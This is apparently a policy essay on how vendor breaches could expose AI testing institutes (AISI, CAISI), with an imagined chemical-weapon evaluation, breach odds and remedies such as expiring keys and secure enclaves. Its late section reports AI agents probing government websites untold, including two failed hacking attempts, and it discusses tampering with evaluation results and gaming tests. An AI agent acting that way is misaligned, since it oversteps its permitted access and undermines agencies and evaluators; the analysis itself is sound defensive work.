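AISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also handles policy on telecommunications, data and research funding. Its staff are civil servants in an ordinary department, but its budget is about eight times CAISI's, so it can afford far more specialists.

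Like CAISI, AISI has relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their general release, and in 2025 they did joint security work with the same companies. Both institutes have therefore handled sensitive information about some of the same products. Access to a model does not by itself mean that either institute holds the weights.

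When the British government launched AISI, it promised the institute priority access to a group of public supercomputers. The largest is the University of Bristol's Isambard-AI, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise built with Nvidia chips. A test that runs there depends on the university and its suppliers as well as on the department. It is less clear which commercial cloud companies AISI uses, who supplies its office email and remote support, and how far its test systems are separate from the department's.

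The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported weak cyber defences in the wider UK government in *Government cyber resilience* (2025). Independent assessors had checked 58 critical IT systems and found significant gaps in their protection. Departments were using at least 228 outdated systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. About one in three cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

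These figures cover the whole of government. AISI is new, so it is less likely than an old tax or benefits office to depend on decades-old software, and it has recruited many technical staff from industry. The shortage of security staff is more relevant to AISI, because it depends on others in government to protect the systems they share.

### Whether either institute has had a breach

It is unclear whether either institute has been breached. NIST's main pages about CAISI mention no breach, but that is very weak evidence that none occurred. Commerce does not have to announce breaches publicly, and its first statement about the 2020 breach did not name the affected bureau.

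An announcement of a breach might not mention the institute even if intruders had taken its files. If hackers read NIST staff email, officials could accurately describe the victim as NIST or Commerce. The Energy Department would be responsible for reporting a theft from a national laboratory in the TRAINS taskforce, and it might not know which stolen documents came from CAISI.

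## How far the breaches carry over to an AI testing institute

The breaches suggest a simple argument about AI testing institutes:

1. Government departments rely on the same commercial vendors.
2. Foreign intelligence services break into departments through those vendors.
3. The institutes are part of government departments.
4. The institutes are therefore exposed to the same break-ins.

The argument holds fairly well for an institute's email and office computers. It is much weaker for the weights of unreleased models, which the institute may never have.

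### Whether the premises hold

Departments share vendors for email and logins, and in 2023 attackers used one stolen Microsoft key to get into mailboxes at both State and Commerce. Sharing a vendor matters less for other products. Several departments bought from BeyondTrust, but only Treasury is known to have been harmed. Two agencies can buy different products from the same vendor, or use separate copies of the same hosted service, so a breach at one doesn't necessarily reach the other.

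The known cases show that foreign intelligence services get into agencies through vendors, but the cases are poor evidence of how often attackers succeed. They include only the breaches that somebody discovered, and agencies also buy from many companies with no known breach.

A breach of a department endangers an institute within it only as far as the two share systems. In 2020 the SolarWinds intruders read email at NTIA, a Commerce Department bureau, but nobody has reported that they reached NIST, which is also part of Commerce. They also got into the systems of the Treasury's headquarters, but the IRS, a Treasury bureau, found no sign of them in its own. CAISI, which is part of NIST, very probably uses NIST's email and login systems, but it is unclear whether its test machines are separate.

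An intruder who breaches the systems an institute shares with its department could therefore reach whatever the institute's staff keep on them. How much the intruder could gain depends on what the material is.

### An imagined project

Suppose an evaluator has two weeks to find out whether an unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and gives the evaluator an API key to a version without safeguards. The evaluator arranges the work by email, saves the key on an office laptop and writes up the findings in a shared online document.

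The project is invented, but the arrangement is common. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that outside evaluators can often only send a model questions and read its answers. Two weeks of access is generous, since AISI and the testing company Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

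The table shows what attackers could reach by three of the routes used in the breaches.

| | Forged mail token | Stolen remote-support key | Tampered network-management update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence with the developer | All of it | Whatever is on the laptop or open on its screen | All of it, if the attackers reach the login system |
| Draft findings | Emailed drafts, and perhaps the shared document | Yes | Yes |
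| API key to the model | Only if somebody emailed it | Yes | Yes, if the tool manages the laptop |
| Model weights | No | Only if the institute had a copy that the laptop could open | Only if the institute had a copy on a machine that the tool manages |

With a forged token, the attackers could read when the developer planned to release the model, who worked on it and how it had performed in early tests. The shared document might be safe, but Storm-0558's stolen key could probably have opened Microsoft services besides email.

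Stolen email can be valuable even if it doesn't contain a model's weights. RAND, an American research organisation, says that a company can keep its weights on secured servers, but its insights into training models more efficiently are also in documents, messages and people's heads. RAND calls those insights strategically valuable because such improvements have halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. An evaluator's email would probably contain few of them, since developers tell most outside testers little about how they built a model.

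The draft findings are the more likely target. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the report of a taskforce convened by the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that outside evaluators' test results can reveal a model's known weaknesses and defences. The report covers private evaluators, but a government institute with the same access could lose the same information. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that looks for such weaknesses, as it describes in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

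Even so, Hurel and colleagues rate test results and the ability to query a model among the less risky things to share. That risk rating seems right for most results, but too low for a draft that records exactly which questions got dangerous chemistry out of a model.

A remote-support key would give the attackers access to the laptop, and through it the API key. They could then question an unreleased model that had no safeguards. They could also train their own model on its answers to a very large number of questions, a technique called distillation. OpenAI suggested in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. A developer that monitored how the evaluator's key was used would have a good chance of noticing the misuse. Limiting the key to the institute's network would not be enough, because the attackers could send their questions from the laptop itself.

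Hurel and colleagues think stolen credentials make all the other dangers worse. Their example is Salesloft, whose Drift chatbot connects to customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service for storing sales records. In August 2025 thieves stole the chatbot's access tokens and used them to copy large amounts of customers' data, looking mainly for keys to the customers' other services.

The tampered update would probably take the most time to carry out, but it could give the attackers the widest access. They would start on a server that controls many others, as the SolarWinds attackers did with Orion, and could reach the login system, the laptop and perhaps the machines that hold the test questions. On those machines they could also change the results to make a dangerous model look harmless. A separate test network would give little protection if the same tool managed both networks.

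### The odds of a vendor breach

Suppose a department has 20 vendors whose products have wide control over its systems, and each has a 1% chance of a serious compromise in any year. If compromises are independent, the chance that all 20 vendors avoid one for a year is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 18%. Over five years, it is about 63%.

This is only an illustration, because nobody has a reliable figure for the 1%. At 0.5% per vendor, the yearly chance falls to about 10%, and at 2% it rises to 33%.

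The vendors are not independent either. They build the same free components into their products, rent servers from the same cloud companies and buy software from one another. The BeyondTrust attackers began with a flaw in another company's application. The same intelligence services also attack one vendor after another. The SVR, blamed for the SolarWinds breach, later got into Microsoft's email.

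Allowing for these links does not make the 18% much larger. If each vendor's chance of compromise stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one compromise cannot exceed 20%, the sum of the separate chances. If compromises tend to happen together, it is lower than 18%, and in the extreme case where either all the vendors are compromised or none are, it is 1%. The links matter mainly because they make simultaneous compromises more likely. A department could lose its email, remote support and monitoring in the same month, and have no tool it could trust for the investigation.

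Attackers who compromise a vendor may also go after only some of its customers. The SolarWinds attackers followed up on fewer than 100 of up to 18,000, or about 0.6%. Multiplying that by 18% gives an institute a risk of about one in a thousand a year, if it is as likely to be targeted as any other customer.

That figure is far too low for an organisation that a foreign intelligence service particularly wants to enter, because the attackers chose their victims deliberately. Nine federal agencies were among them. Even if 100 had installed the infected update, the attackers would have followed up on 9% of them, about 16 times the rate for all customers. For the few targets the attackers wanted most, follow-up may have been close to certain.

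An AI testing institute could well be such a target. According to the think tank CEPA, when Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, AISI was the only non-American body it allowed to assess the model's safety. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to know what Mythos could do had good reason to target AISI.

AISI may become a less attractive target because it could have fewer unreleased models to steal. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the two companies would not give the institute access to new models. That would also make the institute less useful.

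### How AI changes the odds

AI is helping both vendors and attackers find software flaws faster. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes organisations racing to patch these flaws before anyone exploits them. In November 2026 the startup Calif used AI to help find a flaw in Java, a programming language that many large companies depend on. Oracle, which owns Java, issued a fix, and US authorities urged organisations to install it.

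A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Google reported in November that hackers were using language models to do this. Installing updates slowly is therefore more dangerous than before, which is why CISA now allows only three days to patch the worst flaws.

Hurried patching can also take systems offline. On November 17 an internal network that the NSA uses for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted as expected after staff patched the flaws in PHP. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also list failures that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the Federal Aviation Administration. These failures are weak evidence about AI, because the government and the companies saw no evidence of an attack and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

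Faster patching also leaves less time to check an update for tampering. But a few days' delay would have done little against Sunburst, because nobody identified it for months.

Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as it is at exploiting them. This is plausible, since an exploit has to work only once, while a fix must not break any customer's system. If he is right, each vendor's yearly risk is probably rising for now. But defenders sometimes find flaws before attackers do, as Hacktron AI did with the BeyondTrust flaw in January 2026.

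AI agents have also begun to probe government websites without anyone telling them to. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and with data from the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI found that the agents had accessed only public information at the commission, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). Elliott and Huo (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* that the agencies said no private data had been exposed.

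The research lab Transluce found similar activity, not all of it clearly OpenAI's, on other departments' websites. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, describe aggressive probing and two crude hacking attempts that failed. They found no case in which an agent had obtained non-public information.

The agents were using public websites, so none of this was a vendor breach. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and evaluation, and evaluation is the institutes' job. An agent being tested on an institute's own machines might probe the office network in the same way.

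### Objections to the argument

Nobody has reported a theft of classified information in any of the four breaches, which is evidence that separate networks work. That should reassure an institute only a little, because most of its material is unclassified. Even a secretive agency can have trouble protecting unclassified systems. In November 2026 an anonymous source told the Associated Press that attackers had breached a CIA system for analyzing publicly available information, known as open-source intelligence, and that no classified information was involved. It is unclear who the attackers were or whether they came in through a vendor.

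A stronger objection is that developers may keep the weights. The most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), so companies have a strong incentive to restrict access to the weights, perhaps even among their own staff. A RAND report calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, since anyone who steals them can use the model freely.

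If the institute never receives a copy of the model, a thief can't use any of the routes in the imagined project to steal it, and the model is the most valuable target. Much of what remains loses value with time. The developer can cancel an API key and fix a flaw, and secret findings about a model matter less after its release. Instructions for making a chemical weapon, however, stay dangerous.

This protection could weaken if the institutes get the deeper access that many researchers want them to have. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers who can look inside a model are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. But they describe ways to give testers some of this access through an API, so developers could allow better tests without handing over the weights.

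Developers probably also use many of the same vendors as the government. A thief with a Microsoft signing key might be able to read a developer's email without needing the institute's. Where both depend on the same vendor, the institute adds less risk than the argument suggests. It adds more risk where it uses a vendor the developer doesn't, or protects its systems less well than the developer does. The institute also holds findings about several competing developers, which no single company's mailbox would contain.

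To protect the whole industry against such shared weaknesses, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to give AI models, data centres and evaluation systems the same critical infrastructure status as the power grid, with CISA in charge (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The group argues that a single attack could spread across several sectors. The status would give companies access to federal monitoring tools and help after a breach, often for free. NIST already takes part in the monitoring programme, so the change would help developers more than CAISSI.

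### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest remedies require no new network or building. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, access limited to the task, physical security keys for logging in, and a duty to destroy data afterwards. In the imagined project, the developer could make the API key expire after two weeks and limit it to the kind of question the chemistry test needs. An intruder on the laptop could still read the draft, but would get much less out of the model. The developer can do most of this without waiting for the department to improve its security.

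A separate network would protect the draft too, if staff wrote and stored it there. The network would also need fewer vendors. With five vendors instead of 20, and the same 1% chance for each, the yearly chance of a compromise would fall from 18% to about 5%.

A separate network would be difficult to run. From the $10 million a year reported by ABC News, CAISSI would have to pay for another help desk and for people to patch and monitor the network, as well as for the tests. If neglected, the separate network could be easier to break into than the department's. Staff would also have to send findings to other agencies, presumably some of them by ordinary email.

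There seems to be no prominent public campaign to give CAISI a separate network. Hurel and colleagues come closest, advising evaluators to use secure environments for sensitive material. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new laboratory at the Commerce Department, mainly because federal hiring rules make it hard to recruit technical experts quickly. It could have its own systems from the start, but it could just as easily use the department's.

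Testing on the developer's systems has more active supporters, among them Google DeepMind and the non-profit OpenMined. In the simplest version, the tester sends questions to the developer's servers, as in the imagined project. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but the developer can see the questions and could train the model to do well on them.

A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read, is meant to solve this. The developer puts in the model, the tester puts in the questions, and neither can see what the other supplied. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial on Google's cloud service and suggests using the method for sensitive tests by government bodies.

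In that trial, Singapore's AI safety institute and the auditing organisation AVERI each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This was a clear advance on a 2024 trial with AISI and Anthropic, which used only public material, including OpenAI's old GPT-2 model. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* described the practicality of such methods as unproven at that stage.

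CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined that covers tests in which the model, the data or the questions must stay secret, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

Both Google and OpenMined have an interest in the method's success, and Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models. Charnock and colleagues think that such tools must become more efficient and less burdensome before testers can rely on them at scale. An enclave depends on whoever makes the chips and runs the cloud service, and in the Gemini trial Google supplied both the model and the cloud. The enclave also does not protect a report that the evaluator later writes on an office laptop.

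In a June 2026 order, the Trump administration chose classified testing for models' hacking ability. If the imagined project had been on a classified network, attackers could not have reached it with a forged token for the office email service. The network would still run commercial software that needs updates, as the NSA's outage showed, so a tampered update could reach it. But the attackers would find it much harder to send instructions in or get stolen files out.

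Classified testing makes it harder for outsiders to check the government's work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) noted in a letter that reports of the pause in CAISSI's publishing came soon after the June order.

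Other governments also lose information when tests are classified. CEPA writes that they do not want to rely on developers' own claims or on classified American assessments. AISI published its evaluation of Mythos within a week, and other governments would probably have learned nothing from a classified test.

Classified facilities make the most sense for storing model weights, if the government ever takes a copy, and for running tests that draw on nuclear secrets. For a chemistry test run through an API, short-lived keys and a secure place to write the report would remove much of the risk while still letting the institute publish a version of its findings.
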